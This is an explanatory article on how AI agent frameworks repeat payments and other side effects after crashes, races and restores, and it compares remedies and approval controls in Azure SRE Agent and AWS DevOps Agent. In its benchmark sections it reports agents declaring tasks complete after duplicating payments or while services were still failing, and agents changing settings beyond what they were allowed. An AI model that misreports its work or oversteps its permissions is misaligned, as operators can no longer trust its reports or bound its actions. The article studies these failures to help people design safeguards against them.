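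saturation = average number of times the action happened ÷ number of processes

A saturation of 1.0 means that every process carried out the action. Saturation was 1.0 in 36 of the 40 combinations and never lower than 0.933. Each of the 400 runs had one approval, so the action should have happened 400 times, but it happened 2,628 times. With sixteen processes answering at once, the action happened sixteen times in every repetition, which for a $48,000 payment would total $768,000.

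Sixteen simultaneous answers are unlikely in practice, but two are enough to repeat an action if the second arrives while the approved step is still running. Khan tested this with a half-second step and four processes. All four carried out the action when their answers were spread over half a second, compared with an average of about 1.5 when the answers were spread over three seconds. A step that calls a slow bank service or a language model before paying therefore leaves more time for a second answer to trigger another payment.

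The same thing happened with two machines, one next to the database and the other so far away that each query took about 450 milliseconds. When the step lasted five seconds, both machines carried out the action in all ten repetitions. In an earlier attempt with a two-second step, the distant machine's answer always arrived too late to have any effect.

Khan's test puts the side effect in the same node as the interrupt. A graph that asks for approval in one node and pays in the next probably shortens the dangerous period, since the approval node finishes almost at once. But two servers that load the pending request at the same time can still both continue to the payment node. With either layout, LangGraph's own record may not show the problem. After Khan's races, the saved state showed one branch, and only the external count showed the duplicates.

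*A checkpointer that accepts two concurrent writers still scores conformance_level = FULL* describes a related problem that another forum user, bharatnpti, found with two programs and a PostgreSQL database. The user froze one program during a model call, let a second program take over and finish the run, then unfroze the first. The first program saved a new checkpoint that became the latest one, and the run's current history lost the result that the second program had already returned to its caller. Neither program reported an error. LangGraph's own test suite for checkpoint storage couldn't have caught this, because all 89 of its checks use a single writer.

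The usual advice is to handle one message at a time for each run. A reply to MSJavaScript's *How to partially stop the langgraph workflow* tells developers to queue answers for the same `thread_id` and to expect duplicates. The open-source framework leaves this to the developer. LangChain's *Double texting* says that its handling of overlapping runs is a feature of a separate product, LangSmith Deployment. By default, that product's server processes the runs in order of arrival, according to LangChain's *Enqueue concurrent*. LangChain's *Reject concurrent* describes a setting that refuses the second run with an error.

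Queueing should turn the race into the simple case that LangGraph passed, although Khan did not test that server. But if the run has reached a second approval by the time the duplicate is processed, a bare "yes" could be taken as the answer to the second request. Sending the request's identifier with each answer should prevent this.

### Telling a repeat from a fork

Consume-once and fork determinism can require opposite behavior. Suppose the manager has approved the $48,000 payment, the bank has paid, and a second "approve" arrives for the same request. The payment step should not run again if the network delivered the first message twice, but it should if a developer deliberately started a new branch with the same answer, perhaps in a test system.

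Khan proves that no system can get both cases right if the two messages are identical. The saved state is also the same, and the clock can show the same time. Only the sender's intention differs, and the message doesn't contain it, so a fixed rule will do the same thing in both cases and be wrong in one.

Choosing at random doesn't help. Let *p* be the probability that the system ignores the message and *q* the probability that it starts a new branch. It cannot do both, so *p* + *q* ≤ 1, and at least one of the two is no greater than ½. When the correct action is the one with that probability, the system is wrong at least half the time.

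The proof is sound, but it applies only if a repeated request and a new one are both possible and their messages are identical. It doesn't cover a system that uses a request number or idempotency key to distinguish them. It also doesn't apply if a company forbids anyone to fork a live payment run after approval, because every second "approve" is then a repeat that the software can safely ignore. For real payments that seems a minor restriction, since few people need to make the same approved payment twice on purpose.

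The proof also does not justify LangGraph's ignoring the `False`. The second answer in that test differed from the first, and Khan sent it to an explicit old checkpoint. LangChain's documentation describes this as a way both to create a branch and to replay a run, so the request was ambiguous under the documentation, but the software had enough information to detect that the answer had changed. The race between two servers is also a separate problem. Both servers acted before either had recorded the approval as used, and a label on the message would help only if they checked it against a shared record.

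DBOS, a system that records each step of a workflow in a database, shows that the distinction is practical. It has a separate command for starting a fork, and a sender can attach an idempotency key to an answer. DBOS passed every test that Khan ran on it, including a kill while the run waited for approval. It was 2.9 to 5 times slower than LangGraph at responding to an answer, but that difference hardly matters when the manager takes fifteen hours to send one.

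### Claiming the approval before acting

Khan's repair for the race makes each server claim the approval in the shared database before it does anything else. The database allows only one claim for each checkpoint. A simplified version looks like this:

```sql
CREATE TABLE approval_claims (
  thread_id     TEXT,
  checkpoint_id TEXT,
  PRIMARY KEY (thread_id, checkpoint_id)
);

INSERT INTO approval_claims VALUES ('invoice-1042', 'checkpoint-2');
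```

If both servers send the `INSERT`, the database accepts one and rejects the other. The server whose `INSERT` is accepted continues to the payment, and the other stops with an error. This works because the database checks for an existing claim and records the new one in a single operation, which removes the gap shown in the timeline above.

Khan first put the claim where LangGraph saves the manager's answer, and the duplicates continued in every repetition. LangGraph saves that answer in the background while the approved step is already running, so the losing server got its error after it had carried out the action. Khan then moved the claim to where the server loads the checkpoint. The losing server now stopped before it ran any step, and the action happened exactly once in all ten repetitions with each database and in all ten across the two machines.

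The repair is part of a package called REMIT, which also makes LangGraph follow a different answer on a fork and can block invalid state from being saved. REMIT doesn't prevent the race unless the claim is switched on. The claim is off by default because LangGraph uses the same function to load a checkpoint for a resume and for display, so a status page that shows the pending payment can claim the approval and block the manager's real answer. This happened in Khan's own tests. Developers who switch the claim on have to mark every read that is only for display.

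The repair covers servers that share one database and use LangGraph's synchronous storage. Khan did not test what happens when the network between them fails. A payment system would also need a rule for when a server claims the approval and then crashes. Allowing another server to take over the claim could result in paying an invoice that the bank has already paid, but forbidding it could leave the invoice unpaid. The claims table can't settle this because it records which server was allowed to pay but not whether the bank paid.

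### How much weight the results can bear

Khan, the preprint's only author, repeated the tests on separately installed machines, so a faulty installation is unlikely to explain the results. Nobody else has reported running the full set. Anyone can install the finished REMIT package, but its source code and the test repository were private at publication and available to reviewers on request.

Khan is unusually open about mistakes. Khan withdrew some early proofs because they were true by definition and proved nothing. One record of a repeated test was a copy of the original with the machine's name changed, and the project now checks for identical timestamps. These mistakes show why outside access to the code matters.

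Some findings have better support than others. The finding about the ignored second answer came from a public bug report, and the JavaScript user ran into the same problem separately. The test by bharatnpti didn't involve an approval, but it supports the broader point that LangGraph doesn't protect a run from two simultaneous writers. Khan found no earlier report of LangGraph's repeated work after a crash or of pydantic-graph's failure to resume, so those two findings rest mainly on the preprint. Khan also built many of the tests from known bugs, so the number of failures doesn't show how often a typical company would encounter them.

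The results apply to particular versions, and the frameworks change quickly. Some 1.1 releases of LangGraph repeated completed work even after an ordinary approval, but version 1.2.9 does not. Version 2 of pydantic-graph removes the feature that failed. The maintainers of the five frameworks do not appear to have answered the preprint publicly. The closest thing to a response is a reply to bharatnpti on LangChain's forum. Its writer, who gives no affiliation, called the missing two-writer test "a real gap" and asked for a formal issue.

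## Payments repeated after a restore, and ways to prevent them

Several of the duplicates in Khan's tests occurred because frameworks reran a finished step. Zheng and colleagues showed in March 2026 that a payment can also repeat when a framework restores a run exactly as designed, because the language model then writes a second, different version of the payment request.

In one example, a user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent creates a unique reference for the transfer, and the bank pays. The agent then contacts another service to confirm the receipt, gets a malformed reply and crashes. The framework restores the agent to a checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent has no record of the payment, so it creates a new reference and sends the $500 again. The bank checks for duplicates by comparing references, so it finds no match and pays again. Bob has received $1,000, and each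 transfer looks legitimate in the bank's records.

The experiment used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with its built-in checkpoints but with Alibaba's Qwen3-32B as the model. The bank was a simulated tool that recognised repeated references. It paid twice in all ten runs with a restore and in none of the ten runs without one.

Ten trials with one model can't fix the rate precisely, because ten out of ten is compatible with a true rate as low as about 69%. A restored agent would also be expected to produce a different reference, since a unique reference is supposed to be different every time. Zheng and colleagues point out that a model's output can vary even with its randomness setting at zero, because of rounding in the graphics processors.

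They also found at least 45 complaints from users of 12 agent frameworks about repeated or leftover side effects, including emails, code commits and charges. Some of the complaints had nothing to do with a restore, and they don't show how often these side effects occur, but developers are clearly running into them.

### Idempotency keys

The reference in the $500 example was an idempotency key. The receiver stores each key with the result of the request. If the same key arrives again, the receiver returns the stored result and does nothing else. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) describes a further check used by the payment company Stripe, which returns the original charge if the repeated key comes with the same details and an error if the details differ.

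The simulated bank applied the keys correctly, but they did not prevent the repeated payment because the model wrote them. The first key existed only in the part of the agent's state that the restore removed, so the model could not send it again.

### Why checking with the bank first can fail

Alternatively, the agent can check the bank's list of payments before it pays again. Li tested this in 25,930 simulated episodes with nine models. A fault had left the agents unsure whether their first request had worked, but they had not been restored and still remembered making it.

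When the action had gone through and only the confirmation was lost, the strongest models duplicated it in 0.5% of episodes. They looked, found the action and stopped. Weaker models duplicated it in 18%. When the first request was still on its way, however, the strongest models duplicated the action in 56% of episodes:

```
10:00  Agent sends the $48,000 payment; no reply arrives
10:01  Agent checks the bank's list: no payment
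10:02  Agent sends the payment again; the bank pays $48,000
10:09  The first request arrives late; the bank pays $48,000
```

Li proves that no amount of checking solves this in general. Until a late request shows up, the agent sees exactly what it would see if the request had been lost for good. An agent that always gets the invoice paid when the request is lost must send the payment again at some point, so it will do the same when the request is merely late. Waiting longer helps only if the delay has a known limit. If the bank guarantees that every request finishes within a time Δ, and its list lags by at most λ, the agent can wait Δ + λ and then check. With limits of ten minutes and two minutes, it would have to wait twelve minutes. None of the services in Li's test documented a limit on the delay.

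The proof applies to agents that always complete the task. An agent that hands a payment whose status is unclear to a person can avoid the duplicate, but this adds a delay.

An idempotency key lets the agent resend a request with the same key until it gets an answer. When Li made all the simulated services accept keys, the agents used keys in 98% of episodes, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. In every remaining case of duplication, the agent had either sent the first request without a key or changed the key when it tried again.

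*UndoBench* (2026), another test of how agents recover from faults, found a much smaller benefit. Retrying alone led to duplicates in 53% of 960 trials, and adding idempotency reduced this only to 45%. The two benchmarks use different tasks and faults, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Even so, developers should test their own tools before assuming that keys prevent duplicates.

### Letting ordinary code write the key

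The remedy is to take the key away from the model. Ordinary code can build it from the facts that define the payment:

```python
def payment_key(invoice, payee, cents, branch):
    return f"{invoice}/{payee}/{cents}/{branch}"

key = payment_key("INV-1042", "Acme Tools Ltd", 4_800_000, "main")
payment_log.save(key, "sending")           # before the call
receipt = bank.pay(payment, idempotency_key=key)
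payment_log.save(key, "paid", receipt)     # after the call
```

The code saves the key in the payment log before it contacts the bank, so a crash during the call leaves evidence that a payment may have gone out. The log has to be stored outside the agent's checkpoints, because otherwise a restore would remove the entry.

| Event | Key | What the bank does |
|---|---|---|
| First payment | `INV-1042/Acme Tools Ltd/4800000/main` | Pays $48,000 |
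| Restored agent sends the same details | `INV-1042/Acme Tools Ltd/4800000/main` | Returns the first receipt |
| Restored agent spells the payee differently | `INV-1042/Acme Tools Limited/4800000/main` | Pays another $48,000 |

The third row shows that the model can still change the key indirectly. It rereads the invoice after the restore and writes "Limited" instead of "Ltd", so the code builds a different key. The code should therefore build the key from the supplier's number in the company's own database and the amount in the stored invoice record.

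A shorter key containing only the invoice number may be safer still, with the payee and amount sent as ordinary payment details. If the restored agent spells the payee's name differently, a bank that follows Stripe's rules will refuse the request because it has a known key but different details. The company then gets an error to investigate instead of a second payment. Invoices paid in instalments would also need an instalment number in the key.

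The branch label should remain "main" through any number of recoveries and change only when an authorised person deliberately forks the run and wants a second payment. If the software gave every restored branch a new label, the key would change after each crash and would not prevent repeated payments. A company that forbids forks of live payment runs could leave the label out.

A key also works only as long as the receiver stores it. Before relying on one for a run that someone might restore a week later, a developer should find out how long the bank stores it.

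### Durable execution with Temporal

Idempotency keys prevent a repeated request from having a second effect, while durable execution tries to avoid sending the repeated request at all. It runs a workflow from a recorded history, so the workflow can resume after a crash without repeating the steps in that history. Temporal is a widely used open-source durable execution system.

A developer using Temporal divides the job into workflow code and activities. Workflow code controls what happens next and must be deterministic, so it can't call a language model or contact a bank directly. Those calls go into activities, ordinary functions whose inputs and results Temporal records. After a crash, another machine runs the workflow code again from the beginning. Whenever the code reaches an activity with a recorded result, Temporal supplies that result instead of running the activity again.

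A history for the $48,000 invoice might look like this:

| Recorded event | If the workflow code runs again |
|---|---|
| 1. Run starts with invoice INV-1042 | The code receives the same invoice |
| 2. Model activity finishes, proposing the payment | The code gets the same proposal without calling the model |
| 3. Signal arrives: manager approves | The code gets the same answer |
| 4. Payment activity scheduled, with the details and key | The code does not schedule a second payment |
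| 5. Payment activity finishes, with the bank's receipt | The code gets the receipt without contacting the bank |

The manager's answer arrives as a signal, a message that Temporal adds to the history of a running workflow. The workflow can wait for it overnight, and a crash after the signal arrives doesn't lose the approval.

Zheng and colleagues object that durable execution assumes the caller will send identical requests, which a language model doesn't do. This objection seems too strong for an ordinary crash. The model's reply is already in the history at event 2, so the recovered workflow uses the same payment details without calling the model again. The objection does apply when someone rewinds the run to before event 2, because the model must then produce a new proposal. It also applies if a developer puts the agent's whole loop, including the payment, inside one activity. Temporal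 then has no separate record of the steps within it, so a crash near the end can make the agent start the loop again.

### A crash after the bank has paid

The bank can still receive a second payment request if the machine crashes between events 4 and 5, after the bank pays but before the machine reports the result. In this single-call version of the long-known output commit problem, the history records that a payment activity started but not whether the bank acted. Temporal normally retries an unfinished activity, so it sends the request again.

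If the workflow creates the idempotency key before event 4, the key is part of the recorded input, so every attempt sends the same one. The bank recognises it and returns the first receipt. If the payment function instead creates a new random key each time it runs, the bank pays twice, even though the developer has used both durable execution and idempotency keys.

Some banks and older payment systems don't accept idempotency keys. The developer must then choose between retrying, which risks a double payment, and stopping, which risks leaving the invoice unpaid. The same choice arises when a server crashes after claiming an approval. For a large payment, it is usually better to stop after one attempt and have a person check with the bank.

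The gap disappears when the side effect and its record are in the same database. A single database transaction can mark an invoice "matched" and record that the step has finished, so either both happen or neither does. But the company can't include the bank's ledger in that transaction.

### Effect logs

An effect log is a durable record of an agent's side effects, kept outside the agent's state. Zheng and colleagues propose ACRFence, a system that sits between the agent and its tools and keeps such a log. After a restore, it compares each new irreversible request with the earlier entries. If the new request means the same thing as an old one, the system returns the old result without contacting the bank. If the request differs in a way that matters, such as a new recipient, the system blocks it, shows the agent the earlier entry and requires an explicit fork.

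In the $500 example, the restored agent would send its new request, and the system would return the receipt from the first transfer. Bob would receive $500, and the agent could carry on.

A second language model decides whether two requests mean the same thing. It should ignore fields that change between attempts, such as references and times, and compare those that express the purpose, such as the amount and recipient. It could recognize "Ltd" and "Limited" as equivalent, which the simple key could not. But it could also miss a repeat or mistake a new payment for one. For example, if an agent has to pay the same supplier $500 for each of two invoices, the model might treat the second payment as a repeat and return the first receipt. The agent would then report an unpaid invoice as paid.

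Zheng and colleagues did not evaluate the remedy. Their experiments establish the fault, and they leave the accuracy and cost of the second model to future work. (Wang and colleagues list ACRFence as having a prototype, but the original paper's evaluation doesn't include an implementation.)

Like Temporal's history, the log will have no record of a payment if the system crashes after the bank pays but before the entry is written. Writing an entry before the call helps, because the software can then detect that an attempt began and query the bank about it. A used approval can also reappear in a restored agent's state, so the server that checks approvals needs its own record of which ones have been used.

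Whether a restore repeats a payment also depends on where the checkpoint falls. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that returns an agent and its files to an earlier checkpoint. The system takes the results of calls made before the checkpoint from a log instead of making the calls again. It can't undo calls made after the checkpoint, and the restored agent may repeat them. The system gives the agent a summary of the abandoned attempt, which could mention that the invoice has been paid, but the model writes that summary and may leave the payment out.

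### Checking a restore against past authorisations

*When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, August 2026) replaces the second model's judgement with an exact check. In its main example, an agent is buying one laptop for a school. The agent saves a checkpoint, gets the school's approval, chooses supplier R and receives authorisation to pay. It then returns to the checkpoint to compare supplier L with R.

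The restored workspace has no record of the approval or the payment, so an ordinary system might ask the school for approval again, or pay L as well as R. In the proposed design, trusted software keeps a record that the agent can't change. It links the restored approval step to the original one, so the run reuses the first approval. Paying L is a different action from paying R, and the school's policy allows only one of them, so the software does not authorise the second payment.

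Before allowing a restore, the software works out every sequence of steps that could still finish the task without breaking the policy. It then removes any sequence that could make a required outcome impossible. If none remain, it rejects the restore and produces a proof that there is no safe way to continue.

This can rule out combinations of plans that are safe separately. Suppose a company's normal procedure is to approve a software release and then install it, while its emergency procedure is to install it first and report it afterwards. If a run must keep both options open, the software can't allow installation before approval, because that would violate the normal procedure. It can't forbid it either, because the emergency procedure starts with the installation. The check therefore rejects the combination.

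The authors prove that the software needs four kinds of information:

- the structure of the task and the outcomes it still requires
- which calls refer to the same action
- earlier authorisations and the progress of each call
- which rules apply to a call in progress when the restore happens

If any one of these is missing, a safe situation can look identical to an unsafe one. For instance, if a complete list of calls and approvals doesn't show which approval belongs to which purchase, there is no way to tell whether a restored "approve purchase 42" needs a new approval or already has one.

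All 19 of the paper's own tests passed. Accepted checks took between 0.11 and 53.47 milliseconds for tasks with 2 to 128 possible outcomes, which is negligible compared with the time a manager takes to reply. These tests exercised the checker and don't show how a live payment agent would perform with it.

The guarantee also depends on demanding conditions. Every tool call must pass through the trusted software, the record must be complete, and the software must recognise when two requests refer to the same action. The "Ltd" and "Limited" problem therefore returns if nobody has written a rule for it. Like the claims table in Khan's repair, an authorisation record shows only that the agent was allowed to pay.

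### Holding actions back until commit

Another approach is to delay the side effect until the agent has finished its work. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that treats a whole task as one transaction. The agent changes local files in a private copy, while messages, payments and other outgoing actions wait in an outbox. When the agent finishes, the system checks the task as a whole, then either applies the file changes and releases the outgoing actions or discards everything.

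After a crash before the commit, the agent can safely return to an earlier checkpoint and prepare the $48,000 payment again, because the first request never left the outbox. The software only has to make sure that the abandoned request doesn't stay in the outbox with the new one.

The system's main published result measures how well it stops policy violations, not duplicate payments. In 45 risky workflows, the system stopped every action that broke a policy before the action took effect, while checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14. Many of the violations were visible only across several steps, as when an agent summarises a log containing a password and then posts the summary in a company chat.

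Staging is difficult when the agent needs the result of an action before it can continue. In the $500 example, the agent pays Bob and then asks a service to confirm that the money has arrived. The service can't confirm a payment that is still in the outbox, so the developer would have to split the task into one transaction that ends with the payment and another that begins with the confirmation. A crash while the system is releasing the payment also leaves it unclear whether the payment was sent, so the request in the outbox still needs a fixed idempotency key. Once the money has left, Chen and colleagues offer only an audit record and compensation.

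### Offsetting actions in reverse order

Compensation leaves a completed action in place and adds another to offset it. Database researchers developed this idea in the 1980s under the name "saga". A saga divides a long job into steps and pairs each step with an action that offsets it. If a step fails, the software runs the offsetting actions for the completed steps, starting with the most recent.

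| Completed step | Offsetting action | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve $48,000 in the budget | Release the reservation | Third |
| Pay the supplier | Request a refund | Second |
| Email the supplier a payment notice | Send a correction | First |

The reverse order matters because later steps depend on earlier ones. If the software released the budget first, another department could spend the $48,000 while the supplier still had it.

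*SagaLLM* (2025) applies compensation to groups of agents that plan together, along with separate checks on their work. Wang and colleagues describe a later system, Planarian, that records an offsetting action for each remote change and runs those actions automatically when an agent goes back to an earlier point. This works only if the offsetting actions exist and succeed.

Neither condition is certain for a payment. The supplier may refuse the refund or go bankrupt before sending it. The refund request can also repeat after a crash, so it needs its own key. Li's benchmark counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate because the customer was still charged twice. This is probably the right choice, since a company may have to find an extra $48,000 for a week before the refund arrives.

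### Choosing a remedy

The three remedies suit different classes of action:

| Class | Effect log | Staging | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Little use, since an old lookup may be out of date | Unnecessary | Nothing to offset |
| Reversible | Prevents a repeat | Holds the change in a private copy or outbox | Runs the exact inverse |
| Compensable | Prevents a repeat | Holds the action until commit | Offsets the effect, at a cost |
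| Irreversible | Prevents a repeat but can't undo the first action | Holds the action until commit, with no help afterwards | No help |

Wang and colleagues favour staging for actions that can wait, because it leaves nothing to undo. For other actions, they recommend an effect log together with idempotency keys that the receiving service enforces. They compared seven recent recovery systems, including ACRFence, AgentRewind, Cordon and Planarian, and concluded that all seven still require released actions to be checked against the outside service's own records. They compared only the designs, since nobody has tested the seven systems on the same payments.

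A sensible system would hold the $48,000 invoice payment until the manager approves it, send it with a key that ordinary code has saved, and log the bank's response. A separate program would compare the log with the bank statement each day and flag any invoice paid twice and any log entry still marked "sending".

The agent is a poor choice for that last job. Li's agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated an action. Wang and colleagues found a similar problem, though they examined only failed runs. In 68 of the 95, the run contained evidence against the error before it failed, but the agents acted on that evidence in only seven.

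## Azure SRE Agent: approving repairs during an outage

During an outage, the service may stay down for as long as the agent waits for an answer to its repair request, whereas a finance manager can often leave a payment request until the next day.

Site reliability engineers (SREs) keep online services running. When an alert arrives, an engineer first works out how serious the problem is (triage), then looks for the cause in logs, measurements and recent changes. The next step is mitigation, which means getting the service working again even if the underlying fault remains. Restarting a program, adding capacity or going back to the previous software version may take minutes, while a permanent repair can take days.

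Azure SRE Agent responds to incidents in systems on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. According to Microsoft, it can connect to a company's incident management system to automate triage, mitigation and resolution, and it covers widely used databases such as PostgreSQL and MySQL. Microsoft also says the agent can run any action available through Azure's command-line tool. It chooses a repair based on the evidence, so the same symptom might lead to a restart one night and extra capacity the next. Unlike with a script approved in advance, engineers can't know which repair the agent will choose until it has investigated.

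### One restart, two modes

Suppose the agent finds that the web shop's database has run out of connections and decides to restart it. The next step depends on which of the two modes in Microsoft's *Run Modes* applies.

In Review mode, the agent proposes the restart and shows Approve and Deny buttons. Microsoft's sample request to restart a web application includes the application's name, the reason (high memory use) and a warning of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime. For the web shop, the request should also include the number of orders in progress. Only people with the SRE Agent Administrator role can approve. If the engineer on call doesn't have that role, the shop stays down until someone who does is available to approve the restart.

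In Autonomous mode, the agent restarts the database immediately and then reports what it did.

The agent's permissions are a separate control. If it doesn't have permission to restart the database, it asks a user for temporary access. Microsoft says it does this in Autonomous mode too, so a company that chooses that mode to save time could still have an overnight repair delayed until someone responds.

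### Which default applies

A new agent starts in Review mode, but new scheduled tasks and incident response plans start in Autonomous mode. A response plan sets out how the agent should handle a kind of incident. The agent's mode applies only to a plan or task that has no mode of its own. An administrator could therefore see "Review" on the agent's settings page while the agent, following a response plan, restarts the production database without approval.

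Microsoft's documentation gave these defaults in both June and October 2026. Both versions also recommend Review for production incidents, so a company that accepts the default for a response plan gets the opposite of what Microsoft recommends. That is a poor default for an agent that can run any Azure command. During the product's preview in 2025, Microsoft said that any action the agent took on a user's behalf required approval.

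Changing the agent's setting later may not affect existing scheduled tasks. When an ordinary user creates a scheduled task through the API, the software rejects any mode that gives the task more freedom than the agent's own setting. It checks this only at creation, and the task keeps its mode afterwards. An administrator who switches the agent to Review therefore has to check the existing tasks one by one.

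Microsoft advises starting in Review, watching the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, and switching to Autonomous for the patterns the customer always approves. This is sensible, but that period may include few incidents of any one kind. Even after twenty good restarts in a row, the true error rate could be as high as about 17%. An unbroken run of approvals may also mean that the engineer has stopped reading the requests.

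### What Review mode lets through

Review mode pauses only operations on Azure infrastructure, such as restarting a database or changing a network setting. The agent can still send emails, post messages in Microsoft Teams and query outside data sources without approval. During an outage, it could email customers a wrong explanation while its proposed restart waits for approval. A query to an outside service can also leak confidential data.

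Microsoft offers two ways to close this gap. A tool access policy sets whether the agent allows, asks about or denies each use of a particular tool. A hook runs the company's own check before or after a tool call. Tool policies take precedence over the run mode, so a careless "allow" rule could presumably also skip approval for an action that Review would have paused.

Azure SRE Agent can now also investigate systems on Amazon's and Google's clouds. Microsoft says that run modes and tool policies add controls on those clouds, but *Run Modes* lists only Azure operations as ones that Review mode pauses. A company that connects another cloud should test whether a restart there triggers an approval request.

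### AWS DevOps Agent

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a similar agent with a more cautious default. In June 2026, AWS still said that the agent's built-in tools could not change a customer's systems, apart from opening tickets and support cases. According to AWS's *What's new*, on 25 August the agent gained "directed actions", operations that a person explicitly asks it to perform. Directed actions that create or change anything are off until the customer enables them.

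| | Azure SRE Agent | AWS DevOps Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | An SRE Agent Administrator, in Review mode | An operator, for every change |
| What needs approval | Azure infrastructure operations | Each directed action that changes something |
| What the agent refuses even with approval | Whatever the company's own "deny" rules cover | Deletions, changes to the limits on its own permissions, and passing a role to another service |
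| What the record contains | A report of each autonomous action; *Run Modes* describes no approval log | The approving person's identity for each approval and action, and a journal of the agent's steps that the agent cannot alter |

AWS also limits what the agent can do with an approval. *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (AWS, 2026), the standard set of permissions for these changes, covers almost every AWS service except those that manage identities and accounts, but the agent never holds all of these permissions at once. *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)* (Takayama, 2026) explains that an approval produces temporary credentials for the approved operation and resources only. If the agent tried to restart a database other than the approved one, AWS would reject the request. The protection may be weaker for details within an operation, such as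 the new value of a setting.

Takayama tried two repairs with the agent. The first was for a missing firewall rule that had cut an application off from its database. The agent found the fault and proposed restoring the rule, but couldn't do so because the operation wasn't on AWS's list of supported changes. The second was for a missing network route. The agent asked for approval and added the route, and the application recovered.

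An answer to an approval request includes identifiers for the request and the paused tool call, so AWS does not have to match answers to requests by position. The sample buttons in AWS's *ApprovalAction* are "Approve Exact", "Approve Broader" and "Reject". A company should find out what "Approve Broader" includes before showing that button to someone who has just woken up to handle an outage.

Both products can ask for approval, but neither can decide for the company when asking is worth the delay.

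### When is it worth waiting?

A simple formula helps with that decision. The agent should ask for approval if

*p* × *L* × *d* > *r* + *w*

where:

- *p* is the chance that the proposed action is wrong
- *L* is the loss that stopping a wrong action would avoid
- *d* is the chance that the reviewer stops a wrong action
- *r* is the cost of the reviewer's time
- *w* is the cost of the delay.

The left side is the average loss that a review prevents, and the right side is the cost of each review, including reviews of actions that were correct. The figures below are invented for illustration and assume an outage that costs the web shop $5,000 a minute.

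| | Database restart | $48,000 payment |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | 10% | 2% |
| *L* | $40,000 (eight extra minutes of outage) | $48,000 (money sent to a fraudster) |
| *d* | 70% | 60% |
| **Loss prevented, *p* × *L* × *d*** | **$2,800** | **$576** |
| *r* | $50 | $20 |
| *w* | $30,000 (six minutes' wait) | $4 (fifteen hours' interest at 5% a year) |
| **Cost of asking, *r* + *w*** | **$30,050** | **$24** |
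| Ask for approval? | No | Yes |

With these figures, the agent should restart the database without asking, even though the proposed restart is five times as likely to be wrong as the payment. Asking first would be worthwhile only if the engineer answered within 33 seconds. The payment would be worth reviewing even if only one payment in a thousand were wrong.

Whether the restart should wait for review depends heavily on *L*. If a wrong restart would corrupt the order database and cost $1 million, a review would prevent an average loss of $70,000, and the agent should wait the six minutes. The break-even loss is about $429,000. A company needs to know what a bad restart would do to its database before it chooses a mode.

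The formula also leaves out the risk that the reviewer rejects a correct action. Suppose the engineer wrongly denies 5% of good restarts, and each denial prolongs the outage by 20 minutes, at a cost of $100,000. Since 90% of the proposed restarts are good, this adds 0.9 × 0.05 × $100,000 = $4,500 to the average cost of asking. That is more than the $2,800 the review saves, so asking would lose money even if the engineer answered instantly. Wrongly rejecting a payment usually causes only a day's delay and an awkward call from the supplier.

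### How often agents get repairs wrong

The hardest number to supply is *p*. In *ITBench* (2025), Jha reported that agents resolved only 11.4% of the reliability problems in a set of realistic IT tasks. Models have improved a great deal since. In May 2026, Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* introduced a newer version, which tests whether a model can identify the components that caused a failure, but not whether it can repair them. The leading models scored below 50% at launch. On a later leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is first with 56.2%, and the newer GPT-6 Astra is not in the top three.

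In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) tested both skills on 90 problems in live systems on Kubernetes, software for running applications across many machines. The three agents were Stratus, a research system built for this work, and two general coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Stratus and Claude Code used the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Codex used GPT-5.4.

| Problems, without unrelated disturbances | Stratus | Claude Code | Codex |
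|---|---|---|---|
| 34 taken from ITBench and AIOpsLab, an earlier test: repaired | 83% | 72% | 67% |
| The same 34: correctly diagnosed and repaired | 64% | 61% | 58% |
| 13 new kinds of failure: repaired | 59% | 74% | 41% |
| The same 13: correctly diagnosed and repaired | 18% | 28% | 15% |

The new failures included faulty disks and overloads that continued after their original cause was gone. Agents often repaired a system without correctly diagnosing the fault. Across all the tests, including some with a weaker model, repairs succeeded 68% to 89% of the time after a correct diagnosis and 22% to 62% after a wrong one. A convincing diagnosis is therefore useful evidence for an approver, but it doesn't show that the proposed repair will work.

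The newest results come from *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, October 2026), which gave ten combinations of model and agent software an hour to repair each of 20 faults in running business applications. After the agent finished, the test kept sending traffic to the application and then restarted the repaired service or triggered the fault again. It also checked that the agent had preserved the data and changed only what the task allowed. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 64% of its runs at its best setting and 59% on average across settings. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 54%.

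Over all 3,000 runs, agents failed 1,948 times, often for more than one reason:

- In 448 runs, the agent changed a setting it was not allowed to change, usually in a part of the system unrelated to the fault.
- In 782, the repair worked at first but did not survive a restart or the next occurrence of the trigger.
- In 756, the agent declared success while the service was still performing badly.

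An approval point could stop the first kind of failure if the engineer noticed that the agent was about to change the wrong thing. It can't stop the third, because an agent that finishes too early proposes no further action for the engineer to approve.

Agents also spoiled repairs that were already correct. They made every change in the reference solution in 1,638 runs, but passed only 59% of those runs. In 38 of the failures, the agent fixed the database connection limit and then raised it above the safe maximum. An engineer who has approved one change to the web shop's connection limit should therefore get a new request before the agent makes another.

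For the eight models with five computing-effort settings, the pass rate rose only slightly, from 39% at the lowest setting to 44% at the highest, while the average cost per run more than doubled.

A company shouldn't use these failure rates directly as *p* in the formula, because they describe whole runs, while *p* is the chance that one proposed action is wrong. The task designers also looked for weaknesses in current models, and 13 of the 20 tasks used the same application. Still, the rates make the example's 10% look reasonable and perhaps optimistic. Databases seem particularly difficult. Fu and colleagues cite a 2026 PostgreSQL test in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the problems, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system.

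Companies report better results from daily use. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of published research, describes an agent called XiHe that assisted in more than 3,000 incidents in a year and cut the time needed to find the cause by 25.8%. The review cautions that every such report comes from the company that built the agent.

### STRATUS: undo the repair if it fails

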